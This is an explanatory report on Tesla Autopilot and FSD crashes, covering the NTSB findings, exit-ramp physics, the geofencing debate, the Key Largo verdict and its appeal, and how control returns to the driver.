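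Huang did not brake or steer either, although the car began steering left almost six seconds before the impact. A game was the frontmost open application on his phone during the trip, which doesn't prove that he was looking at it in those seconds. The NTSB concluded that he was probably distracted, based on the game, the lack of any detected force on the wheel, and his failure to react.

Huang had also told his wife that the car veered toward that barrier on his morning drive, according to KQED's *Apple engineer killed in Tesla crash had previously complained about Autopilot*. The car's data support his account, showing that it had steered toward the same spot four days before the crash and several weeks earlier, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Autopilot in Spotlight in New NTSB Reports on Crashes* (2020). During one of these episodes, on February 27, the system detected Huang's hands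 on the wheel, according to GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?*. Fox Business' *Tesla driver in fatal crash had reported problems before with 'Autopilot' feature* notes that he corrected the steering on the earlier trips.

Another Tesla owner with the same commute filmed his car at the site soon after the crash. He told ABC7 News that it swerved left toward the divider without warning and that he had to steer away (*Tesla crash in September showed similarities to fatal Mountain View accident*, 2018). So the error was fairly repeatable. The road and the software were enough to send a car into the gore, but an attentive driver could prevent the crash, as Huang had on other mornings. Why people stop watching a system they know to be faulty is a separate question, about complacency.

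### A barrier that had already collapsed

The concrete barrier had a crash attenuator in front of it, a metal cushion that collapses on impact and slows a car more gradually. It was useless that morning because a Toyota Prius had entered the same gore 11 days earlier and crushed it at more than 75 mph, according to NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019). The Prius driver survived with a broken finger and a small tear in the lining of the aorta, but Huang died after hitting the collapsed attenuator at a lower speed.

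The California Highway Patrol responded to the Prius crash but failed to report the damage to Caltrans, whose workers found it eight days later. The workers put out cones and a barricade while a supervisor looked for a replacement. Caltrans installed one on March 26, three days after Huang's death.

The previous September, another driver had Autopilot on when his Tesla Model S hit a highway divider in Hayward, California. But the crash cushion there was working, and he walked away unhurt. He told ABC7 News that the sun had got in his eyes and that the car crashed before he could take over.

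Cars hit the Mountain View attenuator at least five times in the three years before Huang's crash, once fatally, and another car hit it two months afterwards. It had needed more than twice as many repairs as any other attenuator at a left-hand exit in the Caltrans district. The exit was unusually dangerous with or without Autopilot, so the crash may not be typical of how Autosteer behaves at exits.

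In its official finding of probable cause, the NTSB said that Autopilot steered the car into the gore because of the system's limitations, and that Huang did not respond because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied on Autopilot too much. The agency also found that the car's ineffective driver monitoring contributed to the crash, and that the unrepaired attenuator contributed to the severity of his injuries. Tesla later improved the vision software and made the hands-off warnings more immediate, according to GlobalSpec.

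### Starting an exit too late

Basic Autosteer doesn't take exits on its own, but Navigate on Autopilot and FSD do, and they have to begin the manoeuvre while there is still room. At 110 km/h, moving 3.6 m sideways with a sideways acceleration of no more than 2 m/s² takes about 2.7 seconds and 82 m of road. If the car starts with less than that before the gore (the wedge between the highway and the ramp), it has to steer more sharply or cut across the gore. The safe choice is to miss the exit, which adds a few minutes to the trip.

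In August 2026, a Tesla running FSD version 14.3.6 apparently did not make that choice. Fred Lambert, the editor of the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, describes the drive in *Tesla FSD v14 swerved and try to drive me into a ditch*. He was on Autoroute 55 in Quebec at night, in the right-hand lane at 110 km/h. The road was dry and empty, with fresh lines and large reflective signs. As the car passed under the sign for exit 217, its right turn signal came on and it pulled toward the shoulder. The ramp had already begun to branch off behind the car, and there was a ditch ahead.

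In the dashcam video, the car slowed from 110 to 104 km/h as it began the turn. Lambert then grabbed the wheel, and FSD disengaged at 102 km/h. He had driven thousands of kilometres in similar conditions without needing to touch the controls.

This is one driver's account of one event, which Lambert calls an anecdote, so it can't show how often FSD does this or whether it does so more than earlier versions. A missing or ambiguous line could explain the steering in 2015 and 2018, but that explanation is less likely here because the lines were clear. The car also signalled and slowed down, so it seems to have been making an exit in the wrong place rather than losing track of its lane.

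Several faults could produce such a decision. The car may have placed itself too far back on the map. At 110 km/h, a position estimate one second old is off by 31 m. The network may also have chosen the exit in time but acted on it late, or misjudged where the ramp began. Lambert does not say whether his navigation route used exit 217, so the car may not have been meant to leave the highway at all. Finding out which of these happened would require Tesla's logs.

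Drivers had complained of route errors before. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla owners about when and why Autopilot and an early test version of FSD switched off. The car taking the wrong route was one of the reasons mentioned at least five times, and the researchers suggest this may have happened because the map and navigation data didn't match. They recruited through Tesla forums and social media, so the interviews show what kinds of fault owners notice but not how common each is.

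Repainting the road markings would not fix this kind of fault, and a driver can hardly anticipate it. Lambert had no reason to expect trouble at exit 217, whereas Huang knew which barrier his car steered toward.

### Entering the ramp too fast

Speed can cause a crash even when the steering software has chosen the right path. A car going round a bend needs a sideways acceleration of

*a* = *v*² / *R*

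where *v* is its speed and *R* is the radius of the bend. Take a ramp with a radius of 150 m. At 70 mph (31.3 m/s), the car needs about 6.5 m/s², which is two thirds of the acceleration due to gravity. At 35 mph (15.6 m/s), it needs about 1.6 m/s². Halving the speed cuts the requirement to a quarter. Good tyres might just hold the faster car on dry asphalt, but on a wet road it could easily slide off the outside of the bend.

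Engineers often bank a ramp so that the road tilts into the curve, which helps a little. Wang and colleagues' formula subtracts the tilt angle in radians times gravitational acceleration. A tilt of 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees, takes 0.6 m/s² off both figures, so the car at 70 mph still needs 5.9 m/s².

Slowing down also takes more road than drivers may expect. A car braking gently at 2 m/s² needs 7.8 seconds and about 184 m to slow from 70 to 35 mph. Tesla's cruise control begins to slow for an exit only when the driver signals within 50 m of the ramp. After 50 m of braking at that rate, the car would still be going about 62 mph. The rest of the slowing has to happen in the deceleration lane or on the ramp, unless the driver brakes first.

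Tesla warns that cruise control may also not lower the set speed for the ramp at all. If the car begins to slow but stays on the highway, it returns to the set speed, according to Tesla's *Traffic-Aware Cruise Control*.

Slower traffic can hide the problem until the car exits. Suppose a driver sets cruise control to 70 mph but follows a truck at 55 for ten minutes, then takes an exit while the truck stays on the highway. With the road ahead clear, the car will accelerate into the bend unless cruise control lowers the set speed for the ramp. Huang's car sped up in the gore for the same reason.

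Automated steering may be unable to follow a curve even when the tyres have enough grip. Wang and colleagues found that limits on steering force, which makers such as Volkswagen impose to prevent sudden jerks of the wheel, often made cars run wide of their lane on sharp curves. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) found that production systems strayed significantly further from the lane centre than human drivers did on curves, especially tight ones. A ramp can combine a bend too sharp for the automated steering, a speed meant for the highway, and lane lines that have only just reappeared after the split.

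One Tesla driver met a similar combination the day after Autopilot's release in October 2015. *Tesla Driver Using Autopilot Has a Close Call Exiting a Freeway*, by Siu, describes a video of the drive, which is uneventful until the car leaves the freeway. The ramp bends sharply left, its lines are broken and inconsistent, and the car does not turn enough. Siu held the driver responsible rather than the software, because Tesla had said Autopilot was for highways, not exit ramps. However, Autosteer had stayed on as the car drove down the ramp.

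## Why could drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for?

Drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for because Tesla described most of its limits in the owner's manual but programmed few of them into the car. Autosteer could therefore stay on down an exit ramp in 2015. It also worked on main roads with junctions and stop signs. Three fatal crashes on such roads in Florida led to a long argument over whether the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot there.

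### Limits in the manual and limits in the software

In 2019, Tesla mostly trusted drivers to keep Autopilot within its operational design domain instead of making the car enforce the limits. Tesla warned in the Model S manual that Autosteer was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads," but the software let drivers activate it on two-lane county roads, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling in a lawsuit over one of the Florida crashes.

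A written limit works only if drivers read it, remember it and judge the road correctly. "Highway" is a vague word. In the United States it covers freeways, where bridges and ramps keep other roads from crossing, and roads like US Highway 27A in Florida, where trucks turn across traffic. A driver there could read Tesla's warning and believe he was obeying it.

Software can restrict a driver-assistance system to the roads it was designed for, with varying strictness. The strictest method is geofencing, in which the carmaker surveys suitable highways and the car checks its position against a stored map of them. The system won't turn on anywhere else. Near the end of an approved stretch, the car can alert the driver to take over while the road is still easy. But the carmaker has to pay for the surveys and keep them current, and a satellite positioning error of several metres may cause the car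 to register as being on the freeway when it is on the service road alongside.

A cheaper method uses the road types in an ordinary navigation map to allow automated steering on all freeways and no other roads. The car can also cap its speed or require its cameras to detect lane markings. These checks catch different problems.

| What the software checks | Freeway with new asphalt and no lines yet | Country road with clear lines and a stop sign |
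|---|---|---|
| Map of approved roads | Allows steering | Refuses |
| Road type | Allows steering | Refuses |
| Speed | Allows steering below the cap | Allows steering below the cap |
| Lane markings | Refuses | Allows steering |

Autopilot relied mainly on lane markings, which don't show whether a truck may cross the road ahead. Away from highways and limited-access roads, cruise control held the 2019 Model S to 45 mph (72 km/h), though the driver could exceed that by pressing the accelerator. The car could therefore distinguish, at least roughly, the roads Autopilot was designed for from others, but Tesla used that information only to limit speed, not to switch Autosteer off.

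### Cross traffic at Williston and Delray Beach

On a freeway, nearly every vehicle a car meets is going the same way, so a driver-assistance system mostly has to detect the backs of vehicles ahead. In a court motion, Tesla (2025) said that, as of 2019, carmakers had also designed automatic emergency braking and collision warnings to react only to the rear of a vehicle directly ahead in the same lane. These systems were not designed to react to the side of a truck crossing the road.

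On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a Model S east on US-27A near Williston, Florida, with Autosteer and cruise control on. He was doing 74 mph (119 km/h) in a 65 mph zone when an oncoming truck turned left across his lanes. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the collision warning and automatic braking did not activate, and Brown did not react. He died when the car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof. The car then travelled another 910 feet (277 m).

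The NTSB blamed the crash on the truck driver's failure to yield and on Brown's inattention, which it attributed to his relying too much on the automation. It said Autopilot's design also contributed by letting Brown stop paying attention to the road for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against.

Almost three years later, on March 1, 2019, Jeremy Banner died in a very similar crash in Delray Beach. A truck pulled out across a divided highway, and Banner's Model 3 hit the side of the trailer at nearly 70 mph (110 km/h) and passed underneath. He had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds earlier. The NTSB again blamed both drivers, but this time it also said that Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for contributed to the crash.

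If the cars had limited Autosteer to the roads it was designed for, neither man could have used it where he crashed. That might not have saved them, since each truck driver had pulled into the path of a fast car, and people also hit crossing trucks when steering themselves. But both men would have had a strong reason to look at the road, because a car without Autosteer soon leaves its lane if nobody steers.

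### Tesla's and NHTSA's responses

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo to add safeguards limiting automated control to the conditions it was designed for, and to find better ways to sense whether the driver was engaged. Tesla did not respond, according to the Florida court's order, and the NTSB could not force it to.

NHTSA can do more than the NTSB, because it can press a carmaker to recall cars with a safety defect. In its Delray Beach report, the NTSB also criticised NHTSA for having no method of verifying that makers of Level 2 systems had limited their use to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla maintains that NHTSA rejected the NTSB's recommendations, and cites a letter NHTSA sent to the NTSB in June 2020. Even if Tesla is reading the letter correctly, the rejection would not mean that NHTSA thought Autopilot's safeguards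 were good enough.

NHTSA later found a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority," according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. In other words, Autopilot was easy to switch on and had a lot of control over the car, but did too little to make sure that drivers used it properly. Tesla recalled the cars in 2023 to strengthen the driver checks, but still did not restrict Autosteer to the roads it was designed for.

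### The Key Largo crash

George McGee bought his Model S in early 2019, partly to help with a 100-mile (160 km) drive between Boca Raton and the Key Largo area that he made two or three times a week. According to the car's logs, he used Autopilot for 84% to 91% of his driving time. In three months, the system locked him out 23 times for ignoring its warnings about inattention. A lockout lasted for the rest of the drive, but McGee found he could end it by pulling over, shifting into Park and then back into Drive. On average, he had Autopilot running again in two and a half minutes.

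On the night of April 25, 2019, McGee was close to home on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with no divider, several curves, unpaved shoulders and almost no lighting. People often walk along it or stop at the roadside. It ends at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Autopilot had already locked him out once on that drive.

Cruise control would have held the car to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62 mph (100 km/h), which raised the car's kinetic energy by about 90%. Autosteer kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. McGee was on the phone with an airline to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. He dropped the phone and reached down for it.

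The junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet (305 m) away, or 11 seconds at that speed. The car's computer detected the stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car did not sound a warning or brake. Tesla says these detections came from "shadow mode," a background program that collects data for developing future features and does not control the car.

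Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, when the Tahoe was about 46 m away. It showed a visual alert but gave no reason. The alert came too late for McGee to avoid the crash. Even if he had looked up at once and taken one second to begin braking hard, at 8 m/s², he would still have hit the Tahoe at about 49 mph (79 km/h).

The Tesla ran through the junction and struck the side of the Tahoe, which hit Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured. McGee told the emergency operator, "I dropped my phone," and admitted he had not been looking.

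McGee later testified that he had known it was his job, not the car's, to respond to a stop sign, and that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. These beliefs are compatible because a driver can accept full responsibility in principle and still look away for a few seconds, thinking the car will correct the worst mistakes.

### The verdict

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla. On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) calls the result a warning that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver may not work with juries. Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, but the driver in that case had been drinking, and the woman killed in this one was not in the car.

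The jury valued the harm at $129 million. It awarded $59 million of that to Benavides Leon's parents, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), and the other $70 million to Angulo. Tesla owes only its own share of this compensation:

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. The total is about $243 million.

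Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Insurance Journal reported. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the case page of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supports Tesla in the case.

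### The argument that the driver is responsible

McGee was steering with one hand, speeding, and pressing the accelerator when he ran a stop sign where he had stopped dozens of times. He conceded that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. In a post-trial motion, Tesla argued that no car sold anywhere in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was commanding it to go.

Blocking Autopilot on Card Sound Road might not have helped either. The plaintiffs' experts agreed that a block would not have kept McGee from accelerating, and that he could have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers have run the stop sign there and crashed without using Autopilot. On this view, the missing geofence had no proven connection to the death.

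Tesla also defends its decision not to use a geofence, which would have limited Autopilot to certain roads. SAE's guidance leaves the driver of a Level 2 car to decide when and where to use the system. According to Tesla, more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only the Cadillac CT6 had a geofence. Cadillac let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so it had to choose the roads carefully. Tesla required hands on the wheel, and Autopilot used cameras to follow lane markings instead of relying on a detailed map. A geofence would also have stopped careful drivers from using Autopilot on all other roads, which would make them less safe if Autopilot prevents crashes there.

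*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with the appeals court, discusses at length the wider effect of such lawsuits on carmakers' incentives. The plaintiffs claimed that this car needed a geofence, camera monitoring and automatic braking for objects outside its lane because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs them. Tesla could therefore have reduced its legal risk by selling a car with no driver assistance. If juries can treat each safety feature as a reason to demand several more, the Chamber argues, carmakers will introduce fewer, and people will die in crashes that the missing features would have prevented.

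The Chamber also warns against hindsight. Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when it was made, but jurors in 2025 may have found it hard to remember how new these systems were in 2019. New safety technology can become standard quickly, as seat belts did when they went from a novelty to a legal requirement within a decade.

### The argument that the design should prevent misuse

The plaintiffs accepted that McGee was careless but argued that Tesla could foresee such carelessness. Tesla knew from the Williston crash that drivers used Autopilot on roads where trucks could cross, and its cars recorded how often drivers ignored the warnings. If a company knows that many customers will disregard an instruction, and it can cheaply make the product enforce it, the company has less excuse for relying on the instruction.

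Florida law gives this argument some support. Under one of the state's two tests, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than ordinary buyers would expect when used as intended or in any other "reasonably foreseeable" way. The other test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce quotes the first test in full, but its later summary of a manufacturer's duty mentions only use "as intended," omitting the foreseeable uses on which the plaintiffs rely.

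Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, argued that such a design existed. Judge Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida let the jury hear this opinion because Moore had evidence that Tesla could easily have limited the misuse in 2019 and chose not to. Moore counted at least two other manufacturers that had restricted their systems, while Tesla counted one. Even one shows that a geofence was possible, though not that it was normal practice.

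Hindsight is a serious objection to the plaintiffs' claim that the car should have braked for a Tahoe outside its lane, because braking for objects beside the road could cause false alarms and rear-end crashes. The objection is much weaker against limits on which roads Autopilot can be used on, since the NTSB had recommended them to Tesla in 2017, well before McGee bought his car. The 45 mph cap also weakens Tesla's point about maps, because a car that can identify a road well enough to slow down could use the same information to block automated steering.

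The argument about incentives depends on whether Autopilot is like a seat belt. A seat belt protects a careless driver without giving him a reason to look away from the road, but Autosteer can give him one by keeping the car in its lane while he reaches for a phone. If a feature creates a new danger, it is reasonable to ask its maker to control it, even if makers of cars without the feature have no such danger to control.

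Warnings to the driver also do not protect bystanders. McGee had accepted Tesla's terms and could have read the manual, but the bystanders, Benavides Leon and Angulo, had not agreed to anything.

The plaintiffs have the better argument about the design. Tesla knew about the misuse, could have reduced it and had received official advice to do so. Tesla's argument about the cause of this crash is stronger, because nobody can know what McGee would have done if Autosteer had been unavailable. He might have kept his eyes on the road because he had to steer, or he might have reached for the phone anyway. The jury could assign fault to both the driver and the company, and it assigned McGee twice as much as Tesla.

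### What the appeal could change

The punitive damages are more vulnerable than the finding of fault. Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which its courts compare to manslaughter. Fortune (2025) reported that, before the trial, Bloom wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit. She relied on Tesla's marketing as well as its design choices and warnings, according to the defence law firm Wood Smith Henning & Berman. Tesla had claimed in one commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons."

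Tesla's best answer is the ruling in *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), over Jeremy Banner's death in the Delray Beach crash. A Florida appeals court refused to let the plaintiff seek punitive damages because Autopilot had met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misusing it. Federal courts applying Florida law normally follow such decisions. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argues that the Key Largo verdict cannot by itself show the extreme wrongdoing that punitive damages require, because the plaintiffs won under strict liability, which requires a defective product but no proof of negligence.

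Even if the court allows some punishment, it may reduce the amount. Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, according to the Chamber, which gives a limit of $387 million. Tesla's supporters say she should have used the company's own $42.57 million share. Otherwise, as the Chamber points out, a company that was 1% responsible for $1 million of harm would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punishment. The Chamber and the Foundation also argue that the US Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio here. If the compensation stands, the possible results are:

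| Decision on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Award stands | $200.0 million | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| None | $0 | $42.6 million |

Tesla also wants a new trial, arguing that evidence about its handling of the crash data unfairly turned the jury against it. Tesla says Bloom had found no bad faith before the trial. But Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that she sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

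The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have sided with Tesla in the appeal. Florida's legislature could also change the liability rules for later crashes. A bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again, according to Electrek.

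## How does control return to the driver, and what goes wrong?

Control returns to the driver when the car issues a takeover request or when the driver overrides the system, sometimes by accident. Handovers go wrong when the warning comes too late, or when the driver does not realise that Autosteer has switched off while cruise control is still on. If the system fails without warning, the driver takes back control only if they notice the error.

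One California driver had encountered several of these situations within six months of buying a 2014 Model S. According to the NTSB's *Factual Report of Investigation* (2019), he told investigators that a light sometimes came on when the car could not detect lane lines, indicating that he needed to take control, and went out once he was holding the wheel. At other times he turned the wheel himself, which switched Autopilot off, and then he switched it back on. The NTSB interviewed him because the car had hit a parked fire truck in Culver City in January 2018 with Autopilot on, after giving him half a second's warning.

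Basic Autopilot leaves the driver with different work to do after each kind of event.

| Event | Who steers afterwards | Who controls speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover request | Driver | Driver, though the car may begin to slow by itself |
| Driver brakes | Driver | Driver |
| Driver presses the accelerator | Car | Driver, until the pedal comes up |
| Driver turns the wheel, deliberately or not | Driver | Car |
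| Silent failure | Car, wrongly | Car |

### Takeover requests

A takeover request starts when the software detects a problem, such as a lost lane line or a camera covered in snow. The car sounds an alarm and shows a red steering wheel on the display. The driver then has to look at the road, work out what is happening and steer. One of the 103 Tesla owners whom Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed had this happen at a ramp with no visible line. Autopilot disengaged, the alarm went off, the car began to slow, and the owner took over.

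Drivers cannot always tell what triggered the alarm. An owner who worked nights saw the red wheel on an empty freeway and had no idea why. Another took over for 30 seconds, switched the system back on and had no more trouble. Unexplained alarms do little harm on an empty road, but a driver who gets several may take the next one less seriously.

The Culver City driver's light was ambiguous in a different way. It came on because the car had lost the lane lines, but it went out as soon as he held the wheel. He could easily have learned that touching the wheel was enough, when the missing lines meant he might have to steer.

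### Warnings half a second before the car leaves its lane

Even a clear warning helps little if it comes too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the timing of warnings on a closed test track in Chengdu, China, using two unnamed Level 2 cars from different manufacturers. Car A had seven cameras and five radars, and Car B had five cameras and three radars. Each car drove along a straight with its assistance on, then entered a right-hand bend. The researchers ran every test three times and averaged the results.

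The table adds the sideways acceleration each bend requires, ignoring any banking. Each time runs from the lane-departure warning to the moment the car left the lane.

| Bend radius | Speed | Sideways acceleration | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 60 km/h | 1.1 m/s² | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane |
| 250 m | 90 km/h | 2.5 m/s² | Left lane, 0.79 s | Stayed in lane |
| 250 m | 120 km/h | 4.4 m/s² | Left lane, 0.42 s | Left lane, 0.47 s |
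| 500 m | 90 km/h | 1.3 m/s² | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane |
| 500 m | 110 km/h | 1.9 m/s² | Stayed in lane, just | Stayed in lane |
| 500 m | 120 km/h | 2.2 m/s² | Left lane, 0.48 s | Stayed in lane |

Car A's automated steering handled bends that required up to 1.9 m/s² of lateral acceleration and failed at 2.2 m/s². Car B's handled 2.5 m/s² and failed at 4.4 m/s². Both failed well below the lateral acceleration that good tyres can sustain on dry asphalt.

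Neither car issued a takeover request in any test, so Li and colleagues counted the lane-departure warning as one. Car B gave the driver 0.47 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h covers about 16 m. The lane-keeping functions also switched off as soon as the warning sounded, so the driver lost their help just as he or she learned that the car was failing to keep its lane.

The tests covered only two cars, and the site allowed only right-hand bends. Speeds rose in large steps, so the exact speed at which each car fails is unknown. A lane-departure warning is designed to alert a drifting driver, not to hand over control, and a Level 2 driver is supposed to have seen the bend coming. Still, the tests show that a driver who waits for the warning may have almost no time to react.

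Li and colleagues recommend allowing at least 1.87 seconds for a steering takeover, but their tests do not really support that number. They added 0.47 seconds, the Car B warning time, to 1.40 seconds, how close to a collision drivers let the cars get in separate tests with obstacles. Neither figure measures how long a driver needs to take over steering. In the tighter bends, the drivers did not take over because the track was safe enough to let the cars run wide.

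The researchers chose bends because of a crash in October 2022 in which the car gave no warning. A Level 2 car was following its navigation route at 111 km/h when it moved onto a curved exit ramp without slowing down. Its automated steering switched off 2.4 seconds before impact, and the rest of the system switched off 0.65 seconds later. The car held its speed in between. The driver braked and steered only in the last 0.75 seconds, and the car hit the guardrail at 87 km/h.

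### Why drivers take over on purpose

Drivers start far more handovers than cars do, usually for routine reasons. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) studied 17 Porsche employees who commuted for a week in cars that controlled speed but not steering. The drivers intervened 3,335 times over 4,334 km, or once every 1.7 minutes, and recorded the reason aloud after each intervention.

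With every driver weighted equally, 53.7% of the interventions were due to personal preference, such as wanting to go slightly faster than the speed limit. Another 27.7% came from situations the system was not designed to handle, mainly red lights and giving way. Wrong map or sensor data accounted for 12.3%, and 2.3% were accidental.

The total includes pressing a lever to change the set speed, which most people would not call taking over. Porsche employees on rural German roads are also not typical Tesla owners. Still, 77 of the takeovers were accidental, or one every 56 km, even though these drivers knew the system well and had no automated steering to cancel.

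Schwager and colleagues also describe an earlier analysis of 739 takeovers by eight Autopilot drivers and eight drivers of Super Cruise, Cadillac's Level 2 system. The analysis classified the takeovers as normal, braking, accelerating or evasive, but its data came from the cars and did not include what the drivers were thinking.

Many of the Tesla owners Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed took over because they expected a failure. One switched Autopilot off before a particular freeway corner where the map was wrong, then switched it on again afterwards. Another did the same wherever the lane markings disappeared, because the car would try to centre itself in the wider space and there might be a vehicle alongside. A third described exits with no dotted line, where the car drifted toward the middle of the widened lane and then made a "last second crazy decision" at the split.

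Owners also switched FSD off because it embarrassed them in front of other drivers, was slow at junctions, or was hated by their passengers. Some turned it off when they were tired, since supervising it took more effort than driving. If that is common, some drivers go without FSD when they might most want help.

The systems disengaged for fewer reasons, including bad weather, missing lane lines, excessive speed and drivers who seemed inattentive. Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some driver interventions may have been unnecessary, because nobody knows what the car would have done without them.

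The safest kind of handover is probably when the driver switches Autopilot off before reaching a trouble spot, because the driver chooses the moment and already has eyes on the road and hands ready, but this depends on knowing where the trouble spots are.

### Overriding with the accelerator: the Katy crash

Pressing the accelerator leaves the automated steering on, as it did in George McGee's Tesla near Key Largo. This can be convenient, and several FSD users told Nordhoff and De Winter that they tapped the pedal to get a hesitant car through an intersection. But it also lets the driver control the speed while the car steers, which makes it harder to establish who was responsible for a crash.

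On June 19, 2026, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 was heading east on Rose Hollow Lane, a residential street in Katy, Texas, with a speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h). It was daylight and the road was dry. The street ends at a junction where drivers have to turn right. The car went straight on, left the road and crashed into a house, killing a person inside.

The 44-year-old driver told police that he had FSD on, according to *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026). NTSB's preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (released July 15, 2026), confirms that he had engaged FSD. But the car's data indicate that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was going more than 70 mph (113 km/h) when it crashed.

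The NTSB's preliminary findings cover the accelerator and the speed, but do not establish whether FSD was still steering. The headline on Condon's article goes beyond those findings by describing the car as "actually being steered by a human." The findings also do not explain why the driver pressed the pedal to the floor. He may have wanted to go faster, or meant to brake and hit the wrong pedal.

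Who was steering probably made little difference by the end, because no ordinary car could have made the turn. Turning right at 70 mph on a curve with a radius of 15 m requires a sideways acceleration of about 65 m/s², more than six times that of gravity.

The data therefore indicate that the speed came from the driver pressing the accelerator, which is strong evidence against any claim that FSD ran away by itself. It is less clear whether the car should have responded as it did. FSD follows a route and would normally have slowed for the turn, so a designer could argue that full throttle toward a dead end should at least trigger an alarm. But a driver may need full power in an emergency, and a car that limits it could leave him stuck in front of a truck. When the NTSB released these findings, it had not yet determined the probable cause. NHTSA also opened a special investigation of the crash.

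### Cancelling Autosteer by accident

Turning the wheel switches off Autosteer but not cruise control. A driver who does this by accident, perhaps by pulling too hard in a bend, leaves the car holding its speed with nobody steering.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the best evidence of how the return of control to the driver goes wrong. The agency reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It set aside 377 because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully on or had nothing to do with the crash. In 111 of the remaining 579 crashes (19%), the driver appeared to have cancelled Autosteer by accident while cruise control stayed on. None of these 111 crashes was fatal.

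NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes closely. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver's steering overrode Autosteer. The car typically drifted out of its lane and off the road without hitting another vehicle first.

Such short times are expected because, at highway speed, even a small steering error can take a car out of its lane within about three seconds and across the shoulder a moment later.

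The driver may not notice in the first few seconds after Autosteer switches off. When cruise control switches off in an electric car, the driver feels the motor start to slow the car. When only Autosteer switches off, the car keeps its speed and may keep heading down the lane for a while. A chime sounds and an icon changes, but the driver may be looking elsewhere or may mistake the chime for another alert. A driver who still believes Autosteer is on is experiencing mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which automated functions are on.

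The way Tesla checks for hands on the wheel probably adds to the problem. For years the car detected hands mainly by the turning force they applied, so a driver had to pull hard enough to register but not hard enough to cancel Autosteer. Several owners in Nordhoff and De Winter's study had misjudged the force. One said that a nudge in a bend could leave you "on a turn with no Autopilot anymore." Another sometimes hovered a hand over the wheel to avoid disengaging the system by mistake, even though the check was supposed to keep hands on the wheel.

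NHTSA blamed a combination of inattentive drivers and Autopilot's design. Its cautious wording is justified, because a car's data can show how hard a driver turned the wheel but not what the driver believed. The sample also contains only crashes, so it leaves out drivers who cancelled Autosteer by mistake, noticed and steered back into the lane. The figure of 43 out of 55 is therefore not the chance that an accidental override ends in a crash.

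Tesla could make it more obvious that Autosteer has switched off by switching off cruise control at the same time. The driver would feel the car begin to slow, and the car would hit anything in its path less hard. But a driver steering around debris with traffic close behind would suddenly lose speed. Slowing the car more gently might avoid most of that risk, as might a louder warning that the driver now has to steer.

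### Steering against Autopilot's resistance

When NHTSA's staff tried to steer with Autopilot on, the wheel resisted them, and Autosteer then switched off. The competing Level 2 systems they tested paused lane centring while the driver steered and automatically resumed it afterwards.

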